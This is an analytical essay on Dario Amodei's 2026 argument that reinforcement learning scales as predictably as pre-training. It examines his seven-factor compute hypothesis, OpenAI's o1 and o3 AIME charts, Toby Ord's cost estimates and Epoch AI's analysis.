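# Dario Amodei's 2026 case that scaling holds for reinforcement learning

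## The interview and the ideas it assumes

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by having it attempt tasks and making the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. By early 2026 AI companies were spending large sums on RL, on top of pre-training, the phase in which a language model learns to predict text. Outsiders could not tell how much more progress this spending would bring. On 13 February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *We are near the end of the exponential*, an interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei said that RL improves models as predictably as pre-training did, and that RL on enough different tasks will produce general ability.

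If Amodei is right, companies can reach human-expert ability in most fields with more computing power and a wider range of training tasks, without a new idea. If the gains instead stay close to the training tasks, developers have to build in each skill separately, and progress depends on how many they can build.

### The two men and their interests

Amodei formed his view of scaling through experiments between 2014 and 2017, which he described to Patel in a 2023 interview, *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. In his first AI job, at the Chinese company Baidu, he had to build the best speech recognition system he could. He tried the simplest things (more layers, more data, longer training) and saw the same steady improvement each time, then saw it again in game-playing and robotics. He then worked on OpenAI's early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He later left OpenAI and co-founded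 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He left partly because he thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*.

Amodei also has a large financial stake in being right. On 12 February 2026, the day before the interview appeared, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, partly to pay for research and infrastructure. Investors who fund computing power on that scale are betting that it will yield better models, as Amodei argued the next day. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

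This interest does not make the argument wrong, but it matters most where Amodei relies on results from inside Anthropic that outsiders cannot inspect, as he does at one important point. Anthropic's spending also suggests that he was not simply promoting the company. In the same interview he explained why Anthropic was buying less compute than his forecast might seem to justify. Data centers have to be ordered a year or two ahead, and if Anthropic bought more and the revenue arrived even one year late, the company would go bankrupt. Patel replied that this caution looked more like that of someone who expected powerful AI to take longer. Amodei answered that he was fairly sure of the technology but much less sure how quickly customers would pay for it.

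Patel runs no AI company, though he had a small tie to the industry through Labelbox, a sponsor of the episode that sells RL tasks to AI developers. In the months before the interview, he had doubted that such tasks would achieve what the developers hope. His timeline has since moved much closer to Amodei's. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. His reasoning still differs from Amodei's. He expects AI to automate AI research, where results are easy to measure, and the automated researchers to find what current models lack.

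### Pre-training and scaling laws

In pre-training, a model processes an enormous body of text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each point assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. Predicting well takes a surprising amount of knowledge. Amodei gave two examples in 2023. Completing a sum requires knowing the answer, and continuing a story in which one character moves an object while another is out of the room requires keeping track of what each of them believes.

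Researchers measure success by the loss. If the model gave the true next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 2.3 for one in ten. The average loss over text the model wasn't trained on shows how well it predicts language in general, and lower is better.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that predicts performance from the resources used. For pre-training it usually has this form:

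$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here *C* is compute, *L*∞ is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute one added, and *A* and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. If α were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the loss above *L*∞, and a hundred times would remove about 21%. Such gains are reliable but require large increases in compute. Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes such a curve as "as weak as exponential growth is strong".

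This reliability does not extend to specific abilities, which matters for what Amodei later said about RL. In 2023 he told Patel that one could sometimes predict the loss to several significant figures, but that nobody could say in advance when a model would learn arithmetic or programming. He compared this to the weather, where averages are easy to forecast but a particular day is hard. With addition, a model's probability of giving the right answer might climb from one in a million to one in a thousand before it ever got a sum right. So even in pre-training, the smooth curve described an average over all text, and people had to test a model to find out what it could do.

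### What happens in a step of reinforcement learning

A model that has finished pre-training might be asked, for example, how many whole numbers divide 360 exactly. The answer is 24. The model makes 16 attempts, each with its own written reasoning. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has assigned.

A small program compares each final answer with 24. If four of the 16 attempts are right, each of those earns a reward of 1, the other 12 earn 0, and the average is 0.25. A common version of the method subtracts that average from each reward, so each right attempt scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The training process then changes the weights slightly, making the tokens in the right attempts more probable and the tokens in the wrong ones less probable. On a similar problem, the model may now succeed five times in 16. Developers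 repeat this over very many problems.

The model has to find a solution itself, without being shown how. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every attempt's reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that step. Useful tasks are therefore ones the model solves only some of the time, which is why Labelbox's advertisement on Patel's episode offers tools for adjusting difficulty. The program in this example also checks only the answer, so an attempt that reached 24 through faulty reasoning gets the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

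For such practice, the model needs an RL environment, which consists of a task, any tools or simulated software, and a way of scoring the result. The divisor problem requires only a question and an answer key, but office work requires far more. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a cross-border leveraged buyout, the purchase of a foreign company mostly with borrowed money. A company that makes environments hires someone who does such deals to design realistic documents and spreadsheets, a task that uses them, and criteria for success. AI developers buy thousands of such environments.

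In pre-training, the text already exists and the next token is the answer. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that RL "gets slowed down a bit" by comparison because someone has to design what counts as success. This is consistent with his later claim that RL scales in the same way as pre-training, since performance can improve just as smoothly with compute even if sustaining that improvement takes far more human work.

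### Patel's opening question

Patel opened the 2023 interview by asking why scaling works. In 2026 he told Amodei that he had a similar question, but that it had become more complicated for two reasons.

Published results showed how pre-training loss fell as compute grew across many orders of magnitude. Patel said there was no publicly known scaling law for RL, although a few fitted curves were already in print. He also could not tell whether developers were using RL to teach models particular skills, such as working in a spreadsheet, or to teach them how to learn, so that they could pick up such skills by themselves.

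Patel complained more sharply about the missing scaling law for RL in his December 2025 essay. He accused people of using the prestige of pre-training, whose trend was almost as regular as a law of physics, to support optimistic forecasts about RL. This is a fair objection to a forecast based only on that analogy. It is weaker if the forecaster has seen the RL curves, as Amodei says he has, but readers then have to take his word for them.

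Patel's doubt about the purpose of RL is more fundamental, because better charts would not remove it. The essay argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is little point in paying experts to build practice versions of Excel, and if they will not, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not close. By AGI he meant something like the ability to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He took the companies' spending on environments as a sign that they privately expected models to keep learning poorly on the job. He considered the obvious reply that teaching a common skill once in training is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepted this for browsers and other common tools, but thought that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company, or even to one week.

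### Amodei's answer

Amodei replied that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017, which lists seven things that matter, including raw compute, and treats clever new methods as mostly unimportant. He said RL fits this hypothesis as well as pre-training does. Other companies have reported that scores on maths contests are log-linear in the length of RL training, meaning that they rise by the same amount each time training grows by the same factor, and Anthropic sees this on a wide variety of tasks. He also argued that broader training leads to generalization. Early language models learned from a narrow range of text and did badly outside it, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalize. RL is now widening in the same way, from maths contests to code and many other tasks. Why models need trillions of tokens when people manage with far fewer words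 remains a puzzle, but he guessed that it probably does not matter.

Amodei could be right about the curves and still be wrong about generalization. Scores could rise smoothly on every task in the training set because the model was becoming more capable in general, or because it was learning a thousand unrelated skills side by side. Evidence for generalization therefore has to come from tasks that the training left out. The evidence for the curves is also uneven, since the maths results are public but Amodei gave no figures for the "wide variety" of other tasks.

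### The end of the exponential, and the forecast

Amodei used "the end of the exponential", the phrase in the interview's title, to mean the point where models match human experts across the board. He described models progressing from the level of a clever school pupil to that of a clever university student, and then to doctoral and professional work, with programming already beyond that. SmarterX's summary, *Anthropic's CEO Says We're Near "the End of the Exponential"*, calls this point an endgame. Later in the conversation, Amodei said he expected the exponential to continue past it, although extra intelligence might by then be worth less to the world.

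Amodei used "exponential" loosely. He applied it to the capability of models without naming a unit, and it fits poorly with log-linear returns. He estimated that the industry's compute grows about threefold a year. If scores rise by a fixed amount each time compute triples, they grow linearly while compute grows exponentially. Linear growth can still take a model past human level quickly.

Amodei calls the AI he is predicting a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He means AI that has the intellect of a Nobel Prize winner or better, can use the software people use for digital work, and runs in great numbers. He gave it a 90% chance of arriving within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to upheavals, such as a war over Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories, and half to doubt about tasks whose results are hard to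 check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. At another point he put the ten-year chance more loosely at "99%, 95%".

Amodei called his nearer forecast a hunch, with about even odds within one to two years, or "maybe more like one to three". The longer range puts half of the probability before February 2029 and only another 40 percentage points in the seven years after that. Amodei gave these odds when Patel asked when an AI would be as good as a human video editor with six months in the job. Amodei thought a country of geniuses would be able to do that work. In November 2026, Patel wrote in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that OpenAI's GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but still could not be his video editor.

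## Amodei's hypothesis and its seven factors

In 2017, Amodei wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which listed seven things he considered more important than clever methods. He does not appear to have published it. Outsiders know it from his description to Patel years later, when he was slightly unsure of the count ("I think I listed seven of them").

### When he wrote it

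Amodei dates the document to 2017, but he also said that GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT language models, had just come out at the time. OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, so he probably saw the model before the public did. In November 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that he first saw GPT-1's results in 2017. He also remembers that *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the RL pioneer Rich Sutton, came out "a couple years later". The essay is from March 2019, which fits 2017 better than mid-2018.

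Whichever date is right, Amodei wrote the document before he and his colleagues published scaling laws for language in early 2020, so it was a forecast. It is less clear how firmly he believed it. He told Fridman that he gained real conviction between 2014 and 2017, but told Patel that when he saw scaling in 2019 he still gave it about even odds.

At the time, the most striking results from large-scale training came from RL on games. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players in 2016, OpenAI was training programs to play the video game Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar later played StarCraft II. Amodei meant his document to cover this work and robotics as well as language, so RL was part of his hypothesis from the start rather than a later addition to a theory of language models. The game systems had huge compute and a clear goal but no breadth, though, since each could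 play only its own game.

Not everyone at OpenAI shared his emphasis. In an early email that OpenAI has since published, one person there wrote that AI was out of reach because key ideas were missing, and that massive computer clusters, though well worth having, "play a less important role".

### Compute, data and stability

Amodei listed the factors quickly without explaining what each one means in RL, but most of the meanings are easy to infer.

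Raw compute, the quantity of data and the length of training are closely linked. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of weights in the model, and *D* the number of tokens it processes, counting repeats. A model with 10 billion weights that processes a trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²² operations. More compute therefore buys a bigger model, more text or more passes over the same text. Amodei compared these ingredients to the reagents in a chemical reaction when he spoke to Fridman. If a developer increases one and not the others, the others run out and the reaction stops. Too many passes over too little text, for instance, lead a model to memorize its examples.

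In RL, compute also produces the model's attempts, which become part of the training data. Making more attempts at the same tasks takes only more compute, but people usually have to design new tasks. Training for longer gives the model more rounds of practice, and the maths-contest results Amodei cited measure the effect of this. Games are the main exception to the shortage of tasks. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached superhuman level by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Amodei described this to Fridman as one way around a shortage of data.

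The next factor is the quality and breadth of the data. In pre-training, breadth means many kinds of text, and in RL it means many kinds of task. Amodei relies on breadth to argue that training on particular skills leads to general ability. The meaning of quality differs more between the two phases. Amodei complained to Fridman that much of the web is repetitive or written to rank well in search engines. In RL, the problem is more likely to be a scoring program that accepts wrong answers.

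The last two factors, normalization and conditioning, keep the arithmetic stable. If each of 100 layers in a neural network made a signal 10% larger, it would end up almost 14,000 times too large. If each made it 10% smaller, almost nothing would be left. Normalization prevents this by rescaling the numbers along the way. Good conditioning means that one size of adjustment suits all the weights reasonably well, so that training doesn't change some too much and others too little. RL has a similar problem because rewards vary a lot from one batch of attempts to the next. Subtracting the average reward, as in the divisor example, helps steady the adjustments.

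Stability affects how one interprets a plateau. Amodei told Fridman that progress had sometimes seemed to level off because of numerical problems, and had resumed when researchers fixed them.

### The objective

The fifth factor, the objective, determines what the model gets better at, while the other six determine how much training it gets and how smoothly that training runs. Amodei wanted an objective that can "scale to the moon" and gave Patel two examples: next-token prediction and the RL objective of reaching a goal. If both qualify, the rest of the list can stay the same for RL, and more compute, more and broader tasks, and longer training should bring steady gains for the same reasons as in pre-training. In 2024, Amodei had told Fridman that similar scaling laws held for later training stages and reasoning models, "in all of those cases that we've measured".

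RL had a smaller place in Amodei's thinking in 2023. He told Patel that if scaling unexpectedly stopped, he would suspect next-token prediction as the cause, and developers would have to turn to some kind of RL. He worried that a few rare tokens can matter far more than the rest. Suppose a 1,000-token program works only if one comparison sign is right. A model that gives the right sign a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.99 has an average loss only about 0.0007 higher, yet its program fails about half the time. RL rewards working programs, so it trains the model to get that sign right much more strongly than pre-training does. In 2020, Amodei had also wondered whether it was time to spend as much on RL as on pre-training, but he found that pre-training alone could go further than he had thought.

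Amodei never said exactly what makes an objective scalable. At the least, the score has to keep separating better performance from worse as the model improves. Next-token prediction does this because some text is always hard to predict, and self-play does it because the opponent improves along with the player. A fixed set of RL tasks stops doing it once the model always solves them. People can find harder maths problems for a long while, but someone has to keep building harder office tasks. The RL objective therefore scales only as far as the supply of tasks does, so the fifth factor depends on the second and third more than listing them separately suggests.

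The claim that RL is "just the same" has another gap. Amodei's tentative explanation for smooth scaling, which he called pure speculation, is that language contains some very common patterns, such as verbs following nouns, and other rare and subtle ones, such as the theme that holds a paragraph together. Larger models learn rarer patterns, so if the patterns range smoothly from common to rare, the loss falls smoothly too. Even if this is right, it explains only learning from text that people produced naturally over a long time. Companies choose their RL tasks, and the difficulty of those tasks may not be distributed in the same way, so smooth gains in RL need separate evidence.

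Amodei also divided RL rewards into objective and subjective ones. Maths answers and code earn objective rewards because a program can check them. His example of a subjective reward was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences and supplies the reward. He also mentioned "higher-order versions". One is probably Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge answers against written principles, which he had listed among the kinds of RL in 2023. Putting both kinds of reward under one factor assumes that training on judgements can improve a model about as much as training on answers a program can check. Amodei is not quite sure of this himself, since half of his remaining doubt about his ten-year forecast concerns tasks that are hard to check.

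### Sutton's version

Amodei told Patel that his hypothesis was "basically the same" as the one in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built in what people knew about the problem. This helped for a while and then held them back, until someone succeeded with a more general method and far more computing power. For example, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Amodei's own early work in speech recognition fits this pattern.

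Sutton and Amodei both distrust built-in cleverness, but they disagree about what should replace it. Sutton named two methods that keep improving with computation, search and learning. He hardly discussed data, while two of Amodei's seven factors are about it. Sutton also wanted AI agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A model pre-trained on human writing contains much of what people have discovered, and practice tasks written by experts add more. Sutton has since become a critic of language models, so his essay is weak support for Amodei's way of scaling. The scaling hypothesis of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Amodei mentioned alongside Sutton in 2024, is closer to Amodei's view. Gwern treats intelligence as the product of simple learning algorithms and diverse experience, and expects hard and varied problems to force a network to do more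 than memorize.

### What would count against it

The hypothesis doesn't specify how fast capabilities improve, how to measure them, or where improvement stops. Amodei bases his dates on a rough extrapolation. In 2024 he told Fridman that if you "eyeball" the rise from high-school to undergraduate to PhD level, powerful AI seems to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He also had a strong instinct that scaling meets no ceiling below human level, and that there is more room above human level in biology than in, say, speech recognition. The seven factors imply neither these dates nor his view of the ceiling, so someone could accept all seven and still expect human-level AI in 2050.

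The hypothesis is also hard to refute with a plateau. If models stopped improving, Amodei could say that data had run out, that the objective was wrong or that the numbers had become unstable. In 2023 he told Patel that the architecture, the way a network is wired, could also be the cause. The transformer, the design behind current language models, can draw directly on text from much earlier in a passage. Older recurrent networks cannot do this as easily, and Amodei said that scaling them would have given a different slope. This concession is awkward because architecture is not one of his seven factors and the transformer was a clever new method. His claim that cleverness does not matter *very much* allows for some exceptions, but it is unclear how many such inventions it would take to show that the hypothesis was wrong.

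Glenn Lockwood makes a similar complaint about Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei wrote that behind the public's mood swings was a "smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities". In Lockwood's view, this turns scaling laws into something jagged up close and smooth only from a distance. He compares it to how people kept reinterpreting Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles steadily, so that it would still hold. The criticism is fair, because a pre-training scaling law predicts a number that researchers can test by measurement, and "cognitive capabilities" has no such number.

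The part about RL is easier to test. It would be weakened if scores levelled off well below expert performance while developers kept adding compute and new tasks, or if training on a wider range of tasks brought no improvement on tasks left out of training. A new algorithm that reached scores the old one could not reach with any amount of compute would count against the claim that cleverness matters little.

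### Barriers that dissolved

Late in the 2026 interview, Patel asked why learning on the job should be the last missing piece. He noted that hardly anyone had discussed it a few years earlier, and that developers might notice another gap once they solved it. Amodei replied that critics had previously said models could handle syntax but not semantics, picked up only statistical correlations, and could not reason. Then the models turned out to be very good at code and maths. He expected most new barriers to give way to "the big blob of compute" as well, though he allowed that some are real, including the need for data and perhaps continual learning.

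Language models have improved impressively at reasoning. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that models were only beginning to prove fairly simple theorems and made dumb mistakes. In 2024 he told Fridman that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of real software engineering tasks, had risen from 3 or 4% to about 50% in ten months, and that he saw similar gains in graduate-level maths and science. Anyone who had treated reasoning as a fixed limit of language models was badly wrong, which is a good reason to distrust the next confident claim that they have such a limit.

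The fall of past barriers does not settle whether the next one will fall, or how. Amodei acknowledged to Fridman that "nothing but inductive inference" supports the expectation that the next two years will resemble the last ten. He also said that with each obstacle researchers "either find a way around or scaling just is the way around". An obstacle that scaling alone overcomes is evidence for the hypothesis, but if people have to invent a way around it, that shows AI research is going well, which someone who believes in clever methods would also expect. Reasoning seems to have taken some of both, since researchers had to work out how to train models with RL on long chains of thought before they could scale up that training.

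The list of fallen barriers also leaves out difficulties that have lasted, such as the amount of data models need, which Amodei calls a puzzle. Learning on the job also differs from syntax and reasoning, which were supposed limits on what a trained model could do with its input. It concerns whether the model improves after training ends. Patel told Amodei that he still hired people for some text tasks because he had no lasting way to help a model get better at them, as he could with an employee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, has put the uncertainty more plainly than he does. The Decoder reports that she quoted colleagues as saying "the exponential continues until it doesn't". She said the pace had continued every year even though the team had thought it could not, but the team could be wrong about the future.

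### After the interview

Amodei continued to predict steady, rapid progress in later interviews, although the published summaries cover its pace and consequences, not RL. Bloomberg released the interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* in June 2026; a photo caption in Egypt Independent dates the recording to 30 April. In a Chinese version, Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026), he describes a smooth exponential in which gradual change eventually feels like an explosion. He said AI was raising research and development productivity by 20–30%, a figure that was still growing, and he expected no single moment when self-improvement would suddenly run out of control. In February he had told Patel that coding models gave a speed-up of perhaps 15–20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier.

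In February, Amodei complained that the public did not see how close the end of the exponential was. By September he was drawing a different practical conclusion from the same trend, calling the growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). Both positions make sense only if he expects the gains to continue.

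## The published training charts and what each gain costs

Amodei cited two sets of log-linear results to Patel: other companies' published scores on "AIME or other things" (AIME is an American maths contest) and Anthropic's unpublished results on "a wide variety of RL tasks". He named no company, but OpenAI has published two charts that fit his description, so readers can check the maths results at least roughly. Anthropic's results matter more to his argument because they extend the pattern beyond maths, but readers cannot check them.

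### OpenAI's two charts

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model has learned through RL to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported results on AIME, an exam of 15 problems for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% on average, while the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%.

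The announcement also included two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, one against the compute OpenAI had spent on RL and the other against inference compute, which o1 uses while answering. Both compute axes were logarithmic, so equal distances represented equal multiplications of compute, and the points on both charts lay close to a straight line. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, which makes the charts hard to use. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worked out that each axis covered a roughly 100-fold range. Over that range, accuracy on the RL chart rose from about 33% to about 66%. A later version of the chart, with relative numbers on the axes, confirms the range.

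OpenAI extended the RL chart in its launch video for the next model, o3, on 16 April 2025. The chart covered o1's training over a thousandfold range of compute and o3's over a further tenfold. By Ord's reading, accuracy on a different version of AIME rose from about 26% to about 88% across the whole range. OpenAI (2025) wrote that large-scale RL showed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as the pre-training of its GPT models. Amodei told Patel something similar ten months later.

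The presenters did not explain what the compute axis measured. *How far can reasoning models scale?*, from the research group Epoch AI, concludes that it was almost certainly RL compute alone. The first point on the chart had one ten-thousandth of the final o3's compute and still scored about 25% on AIME. If that compute had included pre-training, the model would probably have done very badly.

The gain for each tenfold increase in compute is the rise in score divided by the number of tenfold increases:

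$$b = \frac{S_2 - S_1}{\log_{10}(C_2/C_1)}$$

Here *S* is the score in percentage points and *C* is the RL compute. The o1 chart shows a 33-point gain over two tenfold increases in compute, or 33 ÷ 2 = 16.5 points per tenfold increase. The o3 chart shows a 62-point gain over four, or 62 ÷ 4 = 15.5 points each. On a 15-problem exam, either rate means between two and two and a half more problems solved per tenfold increase. Doubling the compute would add about five points.

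The two results agree well, though they are not independent, because both include o1's training. The straight line also has to end soon, because at 15.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, a model that scores 88% would reach 100% with about six times more. Ord thinks the line is the middle of an S-shaped curve, which flattens at the top. Flattening near 100% would only mean that the exam had become too easy, and researchers would need a harder one to tell whether RL was still working.

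Amodei's comparison with pre-training is fair with respect to the shape of the curves. In the pre-training law, the part of the loss that compute can remove is proportional to *C*<sup>−α</sup>. When α is small, this is close to a constant minus a multiple of log *C* over a limited range, so pre-training loss also follows a nearly straight line when plotted against log *C*. But the evidence for the two lines is very different. Researchers have used pre-training laws to predict the loss of large models before training them. OpenAI showed the results of its RL runs but published no forecast made beforehand. It also wrote in 2024 that the constraints on scaling RL "differ substantially" from those on pre-training, and that it was still investigating them.

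### Evidence from other tasks

OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) covers code as well as maths. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, the early version of o1 earned a rating of 1,258. Further training raised o1's rating to 1,673, and an early version of o3 reached 2,724, better than 99.8% of human competitors. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1. OpenAI attributed these gains largely to more RL. The paper compares finished models without stating their compute, so readers cannot use it to calculate the gain from each tenfold increase in compute.

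The closest public match to Amodei's wider claim appeared two months after the interview. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) showed scores on the model's RL training tasks rising log-linearly with training, both for pass@1 (the share of tasks the model solves in one attempt) and for pass@16 (the share it solves at least once in 16 attempts). Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks that Meta had kept out of training. But Meta measured training in steps and did not publish how much compute a step used. If attempts get longer as training goes on, each step uses more compute than the one before, and a line that is straight when plotted against steps will bend when plotted against compute.

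Longer attempts also complicate OpenAI's charts. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) describes a model with 36 billion weights that was trained on about 10,000 programming problems and tested on 456 contest problems. During RL, accuracy rose log-linearly with the number of reasoning tokens the model used. The researchers then turned to methods that use more compute at inference because they had run into what they call a "training-time compute wall".

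A model can gain from RL by reasoning better or by reasoning for longer. OpenAI increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning tenfold between o1 and o3. If the scores on its chart reflect both changes, 15.5 points per tenfold increase in training compute overstates what RL would have achieved with the length of reasoning held fixed. RL can also improve reasoning without lengthening it. Meta penalized Muse Spark for long reasoning, and for a period the model learned to solve AIME problems with far fewer tokens.

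### Ord's argument about cost

Ord drew a pessimistic conclusion from the same charts that Amodei finds encouraging. He began with an earlier comparison between Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from 3.6. At equal lengths of reasoning, 3.7 was only a little better. Most of its advantage came from making good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. A company pays for this longer reasoning every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training only once.

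Ord then compared the slopes of the two o1 charts. o1's score rose from about 20% to about 80% as inference compute increased a hundredfold, or 30 points per tenfold increase. Ord found similar slopes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a visual puzzle test. Each tenfold increase in RL compute raised o1's score by about half as much, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. A gain that takes 100 times more inference compute would therefore take about 10,000 times more RL compute.

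Written generally, if inference brings *b*<sub>I</sub> points per tenfold and RL brings *b*<sub>R</sub>, then the increase in RL that matches an increase *k*<sub>I</sub> in inference is

$$k_R = k_I^{\,b_I/b_R}$$

The ratio of the slopes is an exponent here, so small changes in it have large effects. Ord rounded it to two. Without the rounding, his own readings give lower figures:

| RL slope, in points per tenfold | RL increase that matches 100 times more inference | Inference increase that matches 10 times more RL |
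|---|---|---|
| 16.5 (o1 chart) | about 4,300 times | about 3.5 times |
| 15.5 (o1 and o3 chart) | about 7,400 times | about 3.3 times |
| 15 (exactly half the inference slope) | 10,000 times | about 3.2 times |

Errors in reading the chart matter even more. If the true rise on the o1 chart were 37 points instead of 33, the figure would fall to about 1,750, and if it were 29 points, the figure would rise to about 13,700. The last column would hardly change, so the conclusion that ten times more RL had roughly the same effect as three times more inference is much safer than the 10,000 figure.

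OpenAI's chart of o1 and o3 scores against tokens used supports the smaller claim. Ord measured the gap between the two models and found that o3, with about ten times as much RL training, needed about a third as many tokens as o1 to get the same score. He found another threefold difference in token use between o3 and GPT-5 on software and science tests. That is weaker support, because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5's RL compute. Ord inferred that it was probably ten times o3's because the gain fitted his rule.

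He also estimated how much more RL would match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which had taken about 100 times more pre-training compute. Two earlier studies had found that a hundredfold increase in training is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference. Squaring the thousand gives a million times more RL. This is the shakiest of his figures, and he calls it an educated guess. One of the two studies was about board games, and the unrounded slopes give about 280,000 to 640,000 instead of a million. Even 280,000 times more RL is far beyond what any company could afford on top of today's spending, so his conclusion holds if the slopes have stayed the same.

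### Why RL was cheap, and why that ends

OpenAI could multiply its RL compute by 10,000 because it started from almost nothing. Suppose that pre-training uses one unit of compute and RL uses *r* units. Multiplying RL by ten then multiplies the total by

$$\frac{1 + 10r}{1 + r}$$

| RL compute before the increase, relative to pre-training | Effect of ten times more RL on total training compute |
|---|---|
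| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

When RL uses about 1% as much compute as pre-training, a company can get the benefit of a tenfold increase in RL compute by using 9% more compute in total. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, the same benefit requires 5.5 times the total compute, because the total rises from two units to eleven.

Amodei described the cheap phase himself in a January 2025 essay, which Epoch AI quotes. He wrote that all companies were still spending little on RL, that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains", and that they were working quickly to raise spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Epoch's estimates for models from that period fit his description. The RL stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model about as good as o1, cost around $1 million and used about 20%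 as much compute as pre-training. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, RL used less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, although that model had also been trained on reasoning examples generated by DeepSeek-R1.

Epoch expected RL compute to catch up with the rest of training compute within perhaps a year. OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1, with ten times the RL compute. At the slope on OpenAI's chart, three such steps a year would add about 46 points a year, if exam scores had that much room to rise. Once RL compute can grow only as fast as total training compute, which Epoch put at about fourfold a year, the same slope gives about nine points a year. Each tenfold increase in RL compute would still add as many points as before, but progress from RL would be about five times slower.

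In July 2025 Elon Musk's xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had already used as much compute for reinforcement learning (RL) as for pretraining. Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite there but were probably close. He expected one more tenfold increase to bring another jump in reasoning and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". A month later, his *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more RL.

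Spending on RL may catch up with spending on pre-training before RL uses as many operations. In RL, a model spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. For its 2026 estimates of research spending, Epoch AI assumed that developers get 15–35% of a chip's peak speed in pre-training but 5–20% in RL. At the middle of those ranges, an operation costs twice as much in RL, so RL would cost as much as pre-training with half as many operations.

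A 5.5-fold increase is not in itself prohibitive, since each new GPT generation used about 100 times the compute of the one before. If a company's compute grew threefold a year, Amodei's estimate for the industry, it could achieve the increase in about a year and a half, and a further tenfold increase in about two more years. Ord's main complaint is that RL improves models too little for the money compared with what pre-training used to do. That worries him because he thinks companies can no longer get much from pre-training either. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he wrote that developers had made little progress in scaling up pre-training since GPT-4, and that OpenAI had quietly retired GPT-4.5, which used about ten times more compute than GPT-4.

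Amodei disagrees. He told Patel that Anthropic felt good about pre-training, which was "continuing to give us gains". Meta has since reported that its new pre-training methods need less than a tenth of the compute its previous model needed to reach the same level of ability. If pre-training still works, expensive RL is one of several things a company can spend money on, and poor returns from it need not stop overall progress.

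### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) came out on 16 February, three days after the interview. Epoch agrees with much of Ord's case, including that extra inference often seems a better use of compute than extra RL for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer, and that RL helps largely by letting models use longer outputs.

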